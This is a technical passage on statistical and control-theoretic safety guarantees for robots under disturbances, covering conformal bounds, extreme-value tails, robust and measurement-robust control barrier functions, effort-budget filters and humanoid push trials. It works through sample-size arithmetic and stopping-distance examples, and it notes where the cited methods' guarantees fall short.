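The software chooses A, B and W so that W is as small as possible and every recorded transition satisfies the equation. If W is a box, this is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The usual alternative is to fit A and B by least squares and then draw a set around the remaining errors. In a simulated comparison, that set was sometimes larger than the true one. The jointly fitted set was too small with limited data and approached the true size as the data increased.

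In a simulation with three state variables, the true disturbance was up to 0.04 in either direction along each axis. After 100 samples, the fitted box had between 93% and 98% of the true width on each axis. Because the shortfalls on the three axes add up, roughly one disturbance in ten would fall outside such a box. Gruber and Althoff's filter therefore enlarged the box whenever it detected a disturbance outside the current bounds. This happened 38 times in 100,000 steps, mostly early on. Each update took 57 ms on average, within the 100 ms control cycle. The filter used its backup controller during the update, but had no formal guarantee until the update was complete.

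Conformance methods test a model against whole recorded runs of the robot. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) calls a model reachset-conformant if every measured output lies in the set of outputs the model could produce from the same starting state and commands. If such a model cannot reach a forbidden area, the real robot did not reach it in any recorded run.

Statistics can extend this claim to new runs. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, keep the engineer's own model and scale its uncertainty sets until they explain all n runs. On average, the probability that they also explain a new run is at least

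1 − d/(n + 1)

where d is the number of scale factors. A stronger version of the formula gives a confidence level, and for d = 1 it reproduces the figures of 59 and 299. With five scale factors, 95% coverage at 95% confidence takes 181 runs instead of 59. A more detailed description of the disturbance therefore costs more data. The premise is that old and new runs are independent and come from the same conditions.

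Lützow and colleagues tested the method on recordings from a KUKA industrial arm. With seven scale factors and 200 recorded segments, the model explained about 98% of new segments, compared with a guaranteed average of 97%. They had smoothed the recordings and reduced them to ten samples a second, so the guarantee applies only to the smoothed signals and does not cover a sharp knock that the smoothing removed.

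*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) reports a smaller test with a one-tenth-scale car. The disturbance set came from 261 samples, pooled from three runs because a set from a single run was too optimistic. On a separate run, 96.4%, 98.2% and 98.2% of the measurements were inside the predicted sets, for targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. The paper reports all three targets as met, but the last result is below 99%. The percentages would fit one or two misses in a run of about 55 steps, which is too short to distinguish 98% from 99%.

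### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not try to explain every sample. It sets a bound that the next error will stay below with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The engineer records n errors that played no part in fitting the model and sorts them from smallest to largest. The bound is the error at rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 errors and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of them it is no larger than the bound. The errors do not have to follow any particular distribution, such as a normal distribution.

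The coverage probability is an average over all the data sets the engineer might have collected. With 19 measured errors, using the largest as the bound gives 95% coverage on average, but there is a 38% chance (0.95^19) that the largest error lies below the true 95% quantile. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that it doesn't needs 59 measured errors.

| Coverage | Smallest sample for conformal prediction | Smallest sample for 95% confidence |
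|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

Lützow and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated drone, giving each method 200 runs and repeating the comparison 50 times. A conformal version of their method, which reserved some runs for setting the bound, fell below 90% coverage in up to 12 of the 50 repetitions. The version that used all the runs for identification never fell below 90%.

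Liu and colleagues update a conformal bound on the error in the disturbance estimate while their robot arm is moving. They compute the bound from a quantile of the most recent changes in the disturbance, and the safety filter tightens its barrier condition by that amount. They state that a known limit on the changes would give a guarantee that always holds, whereas the conformal estimate gives one that holds only with some probability. The conformal estimate also requires the readings in the recent window to be exchangeable. This condition fails if a person suddenly grabs the arm, because all the earlier readings come from undisturbed motion.

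### From a probability to a rate

When a robot operates continuously, its errors will repeatedly exceed a bound that covers 99.9% of them. If an independent error occurs each second, one in a thousand exceeds the bound on average, which is about one every 17 minutes, or 29 in an eight-hour shift. The chance of a full hour without any is 0.999^3600, or 2.7%.

For a 95% chance of a shift without an exceedance, the probability of an exceedance in any given second has to be below about 1.8 in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 20 days (1.7 million seconds) of continuous recording without an exceedance. Arms like the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments run at 1,000 control cycles a second. If the errors were independent from cycle to cycle, they would exceed a 99.9% bound about once a second.

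Real errors often persist from one reading to the next, so exceedances tend to come in bursts, with longer quiet periods between them. A single exceedance also may not cause a collision, for example if the error is in a harmless direction.

### Extreme-value statistics

The largest of 2,000 pushes is little help in estimating a force that occurs once in 10,000. Extreme-value statistics extrapolates by fitting a curve to the tail of the data. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the engineer picks a high threshold λ, keeps the amounts by which samples exceed it, and fits two numbers to them: a scale σ and a shape ξ. Ye and Tang (2026), in *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances*, use this method to set safety margins. If n_λ of n samples are above λ, the estimated tail is

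P(force > λ + x) ≈ (n_λ/n) × (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose 100 of 2,000 logged pushes on the delivery robot exceed 40 N and the fitted scale is 8 N. The result then depends heavily on the shape parameter.

| Shape ξ | Pushes above 60 N | Once-in-10,000 force | Largest possible force |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 in 640 | 68 N | 80 N |
| 0 | 1 in 244 | 90 N | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1 in 152 | 139 N | no limit |

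With only 100 pushes above the threshold, the standard error of the shape is about 0.1, so the data can barely distinguish neighbouring rows. The curve has an upper end only if the shape is negative. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022) estimates that end differently. Its method divides independent samples into batches, fits a curve to the largest value of each batch and checks the fit. If the shape is negative, it calculates a value that exceeds the true maximum with a chosen confidence. If the shape is zero or positive, the fit cannot give a strict upper bound, as *Certifiable Robot Design Optimization using Differentiable Programming* (2022) explains for a related method.

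Ye and Tang deal with distributions that have a positive shape parameter, which statisticians call heavy-tailed. With a shape parameter of 1/3, the bound for a once-in-a-million disturbance is ten times the bound for a once-in-1,000 disturbance, compared with about 1.5 times for a normal distribution. In a simulation of a robot steering past an obstacle, violations were about a tenth as frequent with their margins as with margins based on a normal distribution. The simulated disturbances were independent and heavy-tailed, as the method assumes.

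They also show that large deviations come in clusters even when the disturbances are independent, because the effect of one hard push lasts for several control steps. A correction for this clustering cut violations by a further factor of eight in a simulated chemical process, but by a factor of only about 1.1 for the robot.

### When conditions change

The bounds from all four methods describe only the conditions in which the robot collected its data. Ten thousand brake tests on dry paving do not show how well the robot brakes on wet leaves. The share of the log recorded in each condition also matters. *A Safety-Critical Framework for UGVs in Complex Environments* (2024) defines a model-error bound for ground robots as a percentile over all their operating states, and its experiments include rubber and foam surfaces. If foam made up 4% of a log and caused the largest errors, a 95% bound could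 be too small for almost every metre of foam and still cover 95% of the log.

If an engineer can put an upper limit on how much the distribution changes, a larger bound can compensate for the change. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives a rule for cases where the true distribution's cumulative probabilities differ from the sampled distribution's by at most a known amount. For a 5% risk and a possible difference of 3 percentage points, the engineer uses the 98% quantile instead of the 95% one. This raises the number of samples needed for 95% confidence from 59 to 149. If the difference could be 5 points or more, the rule gives no bound. It also provides no way to know the size of a change before it happens.

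A new bound can change the errors the robot makes. A smaller margin lets the robot drive faster and closer to obstacles, which may make its wheels slip more. Its errors then no longer match those the engineer used to calculate the margin.

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the margin during operation. A simple version adds 9 cm to the margin after each step in which the robot exceeds it and removes 1 cm after every other step. Over a long period, the robot exceeds the margin in about one step in ten, even if conditions change. But this rate is an average, so the exceedances may all occur in the one narrow corridor where they are dangerous. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) concludes that adaptive conformal prediction generally fails to give probabilistic guarantees for control. Its method calculates the worst change in the data that a new controller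 could cause and enlarges the bound to match.

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, recover a guarantee that applies at each moment rather than on average. The robot starts with a large margin that its designers know to be safe, and collects evidence for smaller ones. Each smaller margin has a score that starts at 1. In one of their examples, the software multiplies the score by 1.05 after each step in which the error stays within the margin and by 0.55 after each step in which it doesn't. The software accepts the margin when the score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds the margin. If the true risk of exceeding the margin is at least 10% at every step, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

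A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need only 29 clean steps to support the same claim. With the additional steps, the software can check the score after every step, and the errors do not have to be independent or come from unchanging conditions.

An accepted margin shows only that the risk was low enough at some earlier time. To use it now, Trakas and colleagues need a known bound on how fast the risk can grow as the robot's state, its commands and the disturbances change. In a simulated maze, they set a 30% limit on the risk of exceeding the margin at any step. One adaptive conformal method broke this limit at least once in 99.5% of runs, and another did so in 65.5%. The new method never did, and its most efficient version roughly halved the average margin. The simulation supplied the required bound on changes in the disturbance, but a robot on a pavement would not have that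 bound.

None of these methods gives a valid probability when someone chooses the disturbance to make the robot fail. They can behave gently for 62 steps, until the robot accepts a smaller margin, then push hard on the 63rd. The bound then has to come from a person's physical limits, such as how hard they can push, and from tests that search for the worst case.

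## Forces outside the modelled range

The delivery robot's record limits its maker's claim to pushes of up to 60 N, and a passer-by can push harder than that. A safety filter can allow for pushes up to a known maximum by intervening earlier, but it can resist only with the robot's own brakes and motors, so it cannot allow for every push.

### Building a bounded push into the filter

A robust control barrier function satisfies the barrier condition for the worst disturbance within the bound, instead of for no disturbance at all. For the wheeled robot, the worst case is a steady push towards the wall with the full force F. The brakes supply 180 N, which leaves a braking rate of

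a_F = (180 − F)/60

The filter uses this lower rate to calculate the spare room, and subtracts the push from the acceleration it permits:

h = d − v²/(2·a_F)

u ≤ a_F·(α·h/v − 1) − F/60

With F = 60 N, α = 2 per second and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot may hold its speed only if it is at least 1.69 m from the wall, compared with 1.125 m for the plain filter. At 1 m it has to brake at 1.8 m/s² instead of 0.5 m/s², and at 0.56 m it has to brake fully. The proof for the plain filter also applies to this filter under any push of up to 60 N, because the real rate of change of h is never lower than the one the filter checked. The drawback is that the robot slows down early on every approach, even when nobody pushes it.

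*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this condition for robots that choose a command at fixed intervals. At each step, there must be one command that keeps the next value of h above a set fraction of its current value, whichever permitted disturbance occurs. The paper applies this to a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Describing the robot's motion takes 36 numbers, far too many for an exact calculation, so neural networks learned the values. In simulation, the robot had to jump a 25 cm gap while another network, trained to make it fail, applied forces of up to 30 N anywhere on its torso.

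The robot crossed, landed and stayed safe in 86.9% of 1,000 runs (95% confidence interval 84.7% to 88.9%). The other 13.1% ended in a safety failure, although no force exceeded the bound. Oh and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for exact values and do not automatically extend to learned ones. With a learned filter, the bound may therefore be only the range of forces used in training.

### Where the brakes and motors give out

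The robust filter needs more room as the permitted push grows, and no amount of room is sufficient if the push is strong enough. The table gives the stopping distance from 1.5 m/s under a steady push towards the wall.

| Push | Braking rate left | Stopping distance | Beyond the undisturbed 0.375 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 3 m/s² | 0.375 m | 0 |
| 60 N | 2 m/s² | 0.56 m | 0.19 m |
| 120 N | 1 m/s² | 1.13 m | 0.75 m |
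| 150 N | 0.5 m/s² | 2.25 m | 1.88 m |
| 180 N | 0 | never stops | no limit |

A push of 180 N equals the maximum braking force, so no safe set remains for a robot that is already moving towards the wall. Above 180 N, even a parked robot starts to slide or roll. Better software would not change this, because even a filter with perfect data on the push's strength and duration could command no more than 180 N of braking.

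Slippery ground can lower the limit further. A robot that weighs 589 N needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.31 to brake with 180 N. On wet leaves with a coefficient of 0.2, the tyres slip at 118 N however strong the brakes are. A 60 N push then raises the stopping distance to 1.17 m, about twice the distance on dry ground.

On legged robots, the corresponding limits are in the joints, and they depend on speed because an electric motor loses torque when it turns fast. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the torque of the Booster T1 humanoid's motors at different speeds and set the simulated limits at the point where torque starts to drop. The knee can deliver 60 newton-metres at up to 12.6 radians per second, but the motor that swings the leg sideways at the hip can deliver only 25 newton-metres. That hip motor can resist a push of at most 50 newtons applied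 half a metre above the joint, even if it has nothing else to hold up. A simulation without such limits could train a controller to rely on recoveries that the real motors cannot perform.

Unlike a steady push, a short blow may exceed 180 N many times over and still do limited damage, because it ends before the robot has moved far. Its effect depends on the impulse, which is force multiplied by time. A blow of 50 N·s adds 50/60 = 0.83 m/s to the wheeled robot's speed. The robot is then moving at 2.33 m/s and needs 0.91 m to stop. If the blow lands when the robot is 0.375 m from the wall, at the edge of the plain filter's safe set, the robot hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s, faster than it was driving before the blow.

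The effect of a blow depends on its timing as well as its size. The same blow adds 0.53 m to the stopping distance if it lands at the start of the stop, but only 0.12 m if it lands just before the robot comes to rest.

### Input-to-state safety

Some disturbance can always exceed the bound, so a designer also needs to know how far the robot would then leave its safe set. Input-to-state safety guarantees a limit on that distance. For every disturbance size δ, the robot stays in an enlarged set that equals the original safe set when δ is zero and grows with δ.

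Alan and colleagues derive such a guarantee for disturbances that add to the command, for example when brakes deliver less than the computer ordered. Let L be the amount by which one unit of command changes the rate of change of h. Their filter demands an extra margin that is larger where the disturbance has more leverage:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h + L²/ε

A disturbance of size δ can lower the real rate by at most L·δ. The margin minus this loss, L²/ε − L·δ, is smallest when L = ε·δ/2, and there it equals −ε·δ²/4. The real rate is therefore at least −α·h − ε·δ²/4, which means that h cannot fall below

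−ε·δ²/(4α)

Doubling the disturbance quadruples the possible violation. A smaller ε reduces the violation but makes the filter intervene earlier.

For the truck that had come too close to the vehicle ahead, the largest gap between ordered and actual acceleration was about 4 m/s², and Alan and colleagues designed for 4.5 m/s². They tested nine settings, running each three times against a recording of a vehicle braking hard. In some settings ε was constant, and in others it shrank as h fell, where h is the distance to the vehicle ahead minus the required distance. Shrinking ε in this way concentrates the margin where the truck is close. Four of the settings illustrate the trade-off.

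| Setting | Guaranteed lowest h | Lowest h in the tests | Added following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ε = 0.8 | −40.5 m | +22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| Constant ε = 5 | −253 m | −0.45 m | 3.5 m |
| Varying ε, moderate | −4.4 m | +0.35 m | 4.7 m |
| Varying ε, steep | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

The first setting kept the truck well clear but doubled its normal following distance of 25 m, and its guarantee is too weak to be useful. Letting ε vary improved the guarantee by an order of magnitude with few drawbacks. But even a guarantee of −3.8 m does not rule out a crash, because this design requires only 2 m between two stationary vehicles. In every setting, the truck did far better than its guarantee required. The steep setting had the strongest guarantee of the nine but also the largest violation in the tests, so the guarantee is a poor guide to which setting will perform best.

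The derivation also assumes that the filter can issue a command of any size, but the wheeled robot already needs all its braking force at the edge of its safe set. The last column of the stopping table shows how far it can overshoot. At 180 N the overshoot has no limit, although the formula would give a finite figure for any force. A designer using input-to-state safety on a real robot has to find the largest disturbance at which the brakes can still supply the force the filter commands. The enlarged set also has to be free of obstacles. If the software places the wall 20 cm in front of the real one, a 60 N push makes the robot overshoot by 20 cm without touching the real wall.

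### Replacing the peak with an effort budget

Neither a bound on peak force nor an effort budget is stricter in general. A 60 N peak bound allows a 60 N push of any duration but excludes a 61 N tap. An effort budget of 50 N·s allows 500 N for just under a tenth of a second but excludes 60 N for a full second. The wheeled robot needs 0.56 m to withstand any push of up to 60 N and 0.91 m to withstand any blow of up to 50 N·s, so designers should choose the form of bound that fits the pushes they measured.

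So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, build a safety filter on such a budget. LEAP stands for least-effort adversarial potential. It assigns each state a value, J, which is the smallest total effort that could make the robot fail if the robot carried out its fallback action from then on:

J(state) = smallest possible total of ℓ(disturbance) over time, up to the moment of failure

The function ℓ converts a disturbance into effort per second. J is in newton-seconds if ℓ is the size of the force, and measures a kind of energy if ℓ is the square of the force. J is zero in a failed state and infinite in a state from which no disturbance can cause a failure.

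The wheeled robot is simple enough for an exact formula. Its fallback action is full braking. The cheapest attack on a robot moving towards the wall is one immediate blow, because speed added early has the longest time to carry the robot forward. The blow has to raise the speed from v to √(6d), the speed from which full braking only just fails to prevent contact. This gives

J = 60·(√(6d) − v)

When the robot is 1 m from the wall, J is 57 N·s if it is driving towards the wall at 1.5 m/s and 147 N·s if it is standing still. If it is driving away at 1.5 m/s, an attacker does best to wait until it has stopped, and then needs 172 N·s. The clearance is 1 m in all three cases. As So and colleagues argue against values that measure only the smallest clearance, a robot that has just passed a box is close to it but hard to push into it.

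### What the LEAP guarantee covers

Suppose the designers choose a budget D. From any state where J is at least D, the fallback action keeps the robot safe against every disturbance whose total effort stays below D, because J is the smallest effort that could cause a failure from that state.

A filter can therefore leave the task controller alone while J is above D and switch to the fallback action when J drops to D. For a budget of 50 N·s and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the wheeled robot would switch 0.91 m from the wall. To prove that switching is safe, So and colleagues suppose that the robot fails and consider the last moment when J equalled D. From then on, the robot carries out its fallback action, and only an effort of at least D can make it fail. The proof requires J to be finite and to change continuously with the state.

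This argument counts only the effort since J last fell to D, so recovery effectively resets the count. But not every fallback action leads to recovery. If a push of 45 N·s hits the wheeled robot just as it starts braking at 0.91 m, the robot stops 6 cm from the wall. There, J is only 37 N·s, and the robot stays exposed to a push of that size until it backs away.

Switching can also make the robot jerk between two commands. A smoother version, which So and colleagues used in their main simulations, treats J − D as an ordinary control barrier function and keeps the switch as a backup. A third version avoids switching by keeping J above the remaining budget, but it has to track the effort already used, and few robots can measure the forces acting on them.

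All these guarantees apply to the exact J. For robots more complex than the wheeled example, So and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training. An attacking network searches for the smallest disturbance that causes a failure, a second network estimates the size of that disturbance, and a third learns a fallback action that makes the disturbance needed as large as possible. Two more networks identify the states where the fallback action fails without any disturbance and those where the attacking network never causes a failure. There is no proof that this training converges to the true J, and overestimates are the most serious errors. If the attacking network misses a small disturbance that would topple the robot, the filter's estimate may be 50 N·s in a state where 30 N·s is enough.

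### Simulations and a robot test of LEAP

The first simulation used almost the same model as the wheeled robot. The disturbance peaked above the limits that the competing peak-bound filters assumed, but its total stayed within LEAP's budget. LEAP avoided the obstacle in the runs shown and the other filters did not. Those collisions don't refute the other filters' guarantees, because the disturbance exceeded the limits they assumed. The fairer comparison is with peak-bound filters set to larger limits. The safest of these matched LEAP's safety rate but changed the robot's commands more.

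Three harder simulations used disturbances that the filters had not met in training:

- A car with fixed speed steered past an obstacle while its steering drifted at random. Among settings that were safe in at least 95% of runs, LEAP reached the goal fastest as the drift increased.
- A robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s crossed a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 m/s, some of which suddenly swerved towards it. Low peak bounds led to collisions and high ones held the robot up. LEAP had a better balance of safety and completed crossings than any of the peak bounds tested.
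- Six robots exchanged places while their motors responded late. LEAP coped best as the delay grew. The peak-bound filter kept up at moderate delays and then deteriorated sharply.

In the hardware test, a Unitree Go2 walked through four waypoints while a small Crazyflie quadrotor flew nearby and turned towards it at random. The filter controlled only the Go2, and its training assumed the drone would fly straight at constant speed. LEAP had the highest safety rate and finished closest to the last waypoint within the 30-second limit, followed by the peak-bound filter. The disturbance was the drone's unexpected turning, and nobody pushed the Go2. The result supports using LEAP against obstacles that move unpredictably, but the evidence for physical forces comes from simulation.

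### The capture point

A wheeled robot that has stopped needs no further control to stay upright. A humanoid has to keep balancing, and a push too weak to move its feet can still topple it. The simplest model treats the robot as an inverted pendulum, with its whole mass at one point at a constant height z above the ground. The ground's support acts at a point p under the foot, and the ankle can shift p anywhere between heel and toe. If x is the horizontal position of the mass, then

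acceleration of x = ω²·(x − p), with ω = √(g/z)

The mass accelerates away from the support point, and faster the farther away it is. Position alone does not determine whether the robot can recover, because a mass that is still over the foot may be moving too fast. The capture point combines position and speed:

c = x + v/ω

The capture point c moves at a rate of v + ω·(x − p), which equals ω·(c − p), where p is the support point. If the ankle puts the support point exactly at c, then c stays where it is and the mass comes to rest above it. If c is beyond the toes, the support point cannot reach it, and c moves away ever faster. A robot that does not step can therefore recover only if its capture point is within its foot.

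With the mass at a height of 0.9 m, ω is 3.3 per second. If the robot stands still with 0.1 m of foot ahead of the mass, the highest speed from which it can recover is 0.1 × 3.3 = 0.33 m/s. An 80 kg robot reaches that speed after a sudden push of 80 × 0.33, or about 26 N·s. This is also its LEAP value for a forward push when the fallback action involves no steps. A steady push of about 87 N or more at the height of the mass topples the robot unless it leans into the push.

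Both figures assume that the ankles can together deliver the 78 newton-metres needed to shift the support to the toes. If they can deliver only half of that, the usable foot shrinks to 5 cm and the robot can absorb an impulse of 13 N·s. However, the model ignores arm swings and bending at the hips, which let a real robot absorb somewhat more.

After a larger push, the robot has to step quickly. A blow of 50 N·s leaves it moving at 0.63 m/s, with its capture point 9 cm beyond the toes. If the support remains at the toes, that distance multiplies by 2.7 every 0.3 seconds. The new foot has to cover a point 33 cm beyond the old toe position if the step takes 0.4 seconds, or 65 cm beyond it if the step takes 0.6 seconds. The speed and length of the legs therefore limit the impulse that stepping can absorb.

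Controllers also use the capture point to choose a posture. In *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture*, Yeom, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a humanoid simulate the next second for several combinations of crouching and leaning. Each combination is penalised for how far the capture point falls outside the area of the feet. This penalty is weighed against others, such as those for effort and hand position, so it encourages balance but doesn't guarantee it.

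### Pulls beyond the training limit

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, trained a controller for the Unitree Go2 against a second network trained to make the robot fall by tugging it with up to 50 N. They then used the controller as the fallback of a safety filter on the real robot while a person tugged it from different angles. The robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds, despite force peaks above 120 N. A controller trained by an earlier method with the same 50 N limit failed in a separate test, where the force peaked below 120 N. The person pulled by hand, so the forces in the two tests were not identical.

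MAGICS proves that, under certain conditions and from a starting point close enough to a solution, training brings the two networks to a state where neither can gain by a small change. This does not imply that the robot never falls under a force of 50 N, let alone 120 N.

The wheeled robot can survive a push of twice its bound if the push is brief. Suppose its filter allows for a steady 60 N and the robot starts braking 0.5625 m from the wall. If a 120 N push then begins and lasts 0.2 seconds, the robot stops after 0.5617 m, less than a millimetre from the wall. If the same push lasts 0.3 seconds, the robot needs 0.645 m and crashes. The robot survives the shorter push because the filter left enough room for a 60 N push lasting the whole stop, and the 120 N push used almost all of that room. Similarly, a brief 120 N tug on a legged robot may be a milder test than 50 N held for a second.

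Surviving forces beyond the bound is therefore evidence that the robot has some margin against forces like the ones it received. A guarantee has to cover every combination of direction, duration, point of contact and moment in the stride. A 25-second trial samples only a few of these, and the person pulling may not have applied the worst one.

### Push trials on humanoids in 2026

Yeom and colleagues tested three versions of their controller on a Unitree G1 humanoid, running each ten times per condition. They trained the full version with varying hand positions and with forces on the hands, the second with varying hand positions only, and the third with neither. A trial counted as a failure if the robot lost its balance, took a step it could not recover from or needed the overhead safety frame.

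| Disturbance | Neither | Hand positions only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso pull, 40–60 N | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Torso push, force not measured | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Hand pull, 20–40 N | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Hand pull, 50–70 N | not tested | not tested | 10 |
| Hand push, force not measured | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Sideways hand pull, 40–60 N | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The three versions differ little when someone pulls the torso but greatly when someone pulls a hand, so a force limit stated only for the torso would have hidden the main weakness of two of them. The full version makes the hands yield to force, using a calculation that caps the force at 40 N. It still succeeded in all ten pulls of 50 to 70 N.

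In simulation, Yeom and colleagues raised the force until the controllers failed. They pushed the torso of a crouching robot and counted only falls as failures. At 60 N, the full version stayed up in 76% to 81% of runs, depending on how it chose its posture, while the version without force training stayed up in 22%. At the highest forces, 80 N standing and 90 N crouching, the full version succeeded in 13% to 18% of runs and the other two versions in none. Performance declined gradually as the force increased, so surviving one push is weak evidence that the robot will survive another at the same force.

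Impacts are harder to measure than pulls. Chen and colleagues hit the Booster T1 with a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m, and the robot recovered without falling. They estimate the impulse at up to about 50 N·s, which is roughly the ball's entire momentum, since a free fall from 1.3 m gives a speed of 5 m/s. The robot receives that much if the ball stops on contact, and less if the ball keeps moving forward or glances off. Chen and colleagues don't report the number of trials, so the result shows that recovery is possible but not how often it fails.

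Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, report a more informative measure, the impulse that a simulated humanoid survives in 80% of trials. Unlike a peak force, it combines force, duration and success rate in one number. Their training method, which rewards patterns of momentum and foot force taken from physically consistent walking, raised this impulse by 16.7% over the best competing method and cut the average recovery time by 47.9%. But the robot still falls in one of five trials at that impulse. A safety claim would need the impulse for 99% or 99.9% survival, and an improvement at 80% may not carry over to those levels. The researchers pushed the real robot by hand, only as a demonstration.

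### Ten successes in ten trials

Ten successes in ten independent trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 26%, by the same calculation as for the 30 warehouse runs. The limit is 39% for nine successes and 51% for eight. Pooling the full version's twenty successful hand pulls gives a limit of 14%, although they mix two ranges of force.

Small trials are better at comparing controllers, if the difference is large. On the torso pull, the full version succeeded in all ten trials and each of the others in eight. If two equally good controllers failed twice in twenty trials between them, both failures would fall on the same controller 47% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. On the hand pull, the chance that all the failures would fall on one of two equally good controllers is 3% for ten successes against five, and about 1 in 8,000 for ten against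 one. Yeom and colleagues therefore base their main claim on the hand trials rather than the torso trials.

Showing a failure rate below 1% would require 299 trials without a failure, which would take about five hours at one pull a minute. The result would apply only to pulls like those in the trials. In those trials, the robot's hand targets stayed fixed, and one operator took part in all the hardware experiments.

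## Poor sensing and fast-changing surroundings

A safety filter checks its condition at the estimated state, so its proof holds only for that estimate. The real robot can leave the safe set while the log shows nothing wrong. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reports such a case on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot that had to stop before a line. A camera system estimated its position, with an error that the researchers put at 0.4 m at most. When the Segway drove at 1 m/s with a plain filter, its estimated position stayed behind the line but its true position crossed it.

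### What the readings can determine

The state that matters for safety is observable if the sensor readings are enough to determine it. One laser reading gives the distance to a wall, and a second reading a tenth of a second later makes the robot's speed observable too. Repeated readings do not help when a parked van may be hiding a person. They are the same whether or not anyone is there, until the person steps out or the robot moves to where it can see behind the van.

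*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state. Its filter allows for any small errors in how perception software learns that correspondence. With the van, two different states produce the same measurement, so the assumption is false and more training data cannot make it true.

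### The measurement-robust filter

A measurement-robust control barrier function adds a margin to the barrier condition that grows with the error bound:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h + ε·(k₁ + k₂ + k₃·|u|)

The software computes every term at the estimated state, which differs from the true state by at most ε. The constants limit how much each part of the condition can change per unit of estimation error: k₁ applies to the part of the rate of change that does not depend on the command, k₂ to α·h, and k₃ to the effect of each unit of command u. The added margin is therefore at least as large as any drop in the condition between the estimated and true states, so the plain barrier condition still holds at the true state.

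If only the wheeled robot's distance reading is uncertain, k₁ and k₃ are zero, k₂ equals α, and the margin has the same effect as subtracting ε from the measured distance. At a speed of 1.5 m/s and a measured distance of 1 m, the plain filter requires braking at 0.5 m/s². An error bound of 0.1 m raises this to 0.9 m/s², and the Segway's bound of 0.4 m would raise it to 2.1 m/s².

If the speed is also uncertain, k₃ is no longer zero, and a hard command uses up additional margin because the software cannot predict its effect exactly.

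With the added margin, the Segway's estimated and true positions both stayed behind the line. The guarantee was slightly weaker than the theorem suggests, because Cosner and colleagues found some of the constants by sampling simulated states and taking the steepest slope. If the slope were steeper somewhere between the samples, the margin would be too small.

### When no command satisfies the condition

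The filter may have no solution because the brakes are too weak. Suppose the wheeled robot is moving at 1.5 m/s with a reading of 0.8 m when fog raises the error bound from 0.1 m to 0.5 m. Only 0.3 m of floor is now certain to be clear, but the robot needs 0.375 m to stop. To prevent this, designers have to limit how fast the bound can grow or make the robot always drive as if it were in fog.

Stronger motors can't always make up for uncertainty about a robot's state. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) sets out the condition that must hold even if motor strength is unlimited. At every state estimate, either the command's effect on h must be large enough to outweigh the uncertainty in that effect, or the robot's motion without any command must already leave enough margin. If neither is true, no command satisfies the safety condition, however large it is.

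Suppose the wheeled robot is moving forward at an estimated 0.2 m/s, with an error of up to 0.3 m/s. The robot might be rolling backwards, so the formula counts no benefit from braking. With α at 2 per second and constants that cover speeds up to 1.5 m/s, the condition has no solution within about 0.41 m of a wall. But the robot could stop in about 4 cm even from 0.5 m/s, the highest speed consistent with the estimate. The formula is too cautious because it adds up worst cases that cannot all occur together.

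When no command can meet the safety condition, software usually relies on a slack variable, which lets the optimiser violate the condition at a high penalty. The robot then always receives a command, but the guarantee no longer holds when the slack is above zero. Designers should therefore log the slack and treat a non-zero value as a reason to trigger the fallback action.

Nanayakkara and colleagues propose a filter that does not need the error bound to compute its commands. It adds a margin of γ₁·L + γ₂·L², where L is again the command's effect on the rate of change of h, and the designer chooses the weights γ₁ and γ₂. Small errors leave the original safe set intact, and larger ones enlarge it, as in input-to-state safety. Calculating the size of the enlarged set still requires the error bound.

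Without limits on the motors, such a filter exists whenever a plain one does, but its weights are hard to choose. In a simulated corridor, errors of 0.1 in each part of the state estimate were enough for a robot with a plain filter to leave the safe set. With both weights at 2 and the same errors, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and stopped following its path. Very large weights can even reduce the tolerable error, because small changes in the estimate then cause large changes in the command.

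*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with limited motors directly. Its method simulates an escape from the estimated state and tightens the safety conditions along it to allow for estimation error. If the estimate is inside the tightened set, the true state is inside the safe set and at least one safe command exists. The tightening leaves the robot a smaller set to operate in.

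### Measurement-robust filters in trials

A filter can also require a single command that is safe for every state the robot might be in. But if the robot is facing a pillar and its sideways position is uncertain by 20 cm, steering left is correct for some of its possible positions and wrong for others, so the filter is slow to choose a direction.

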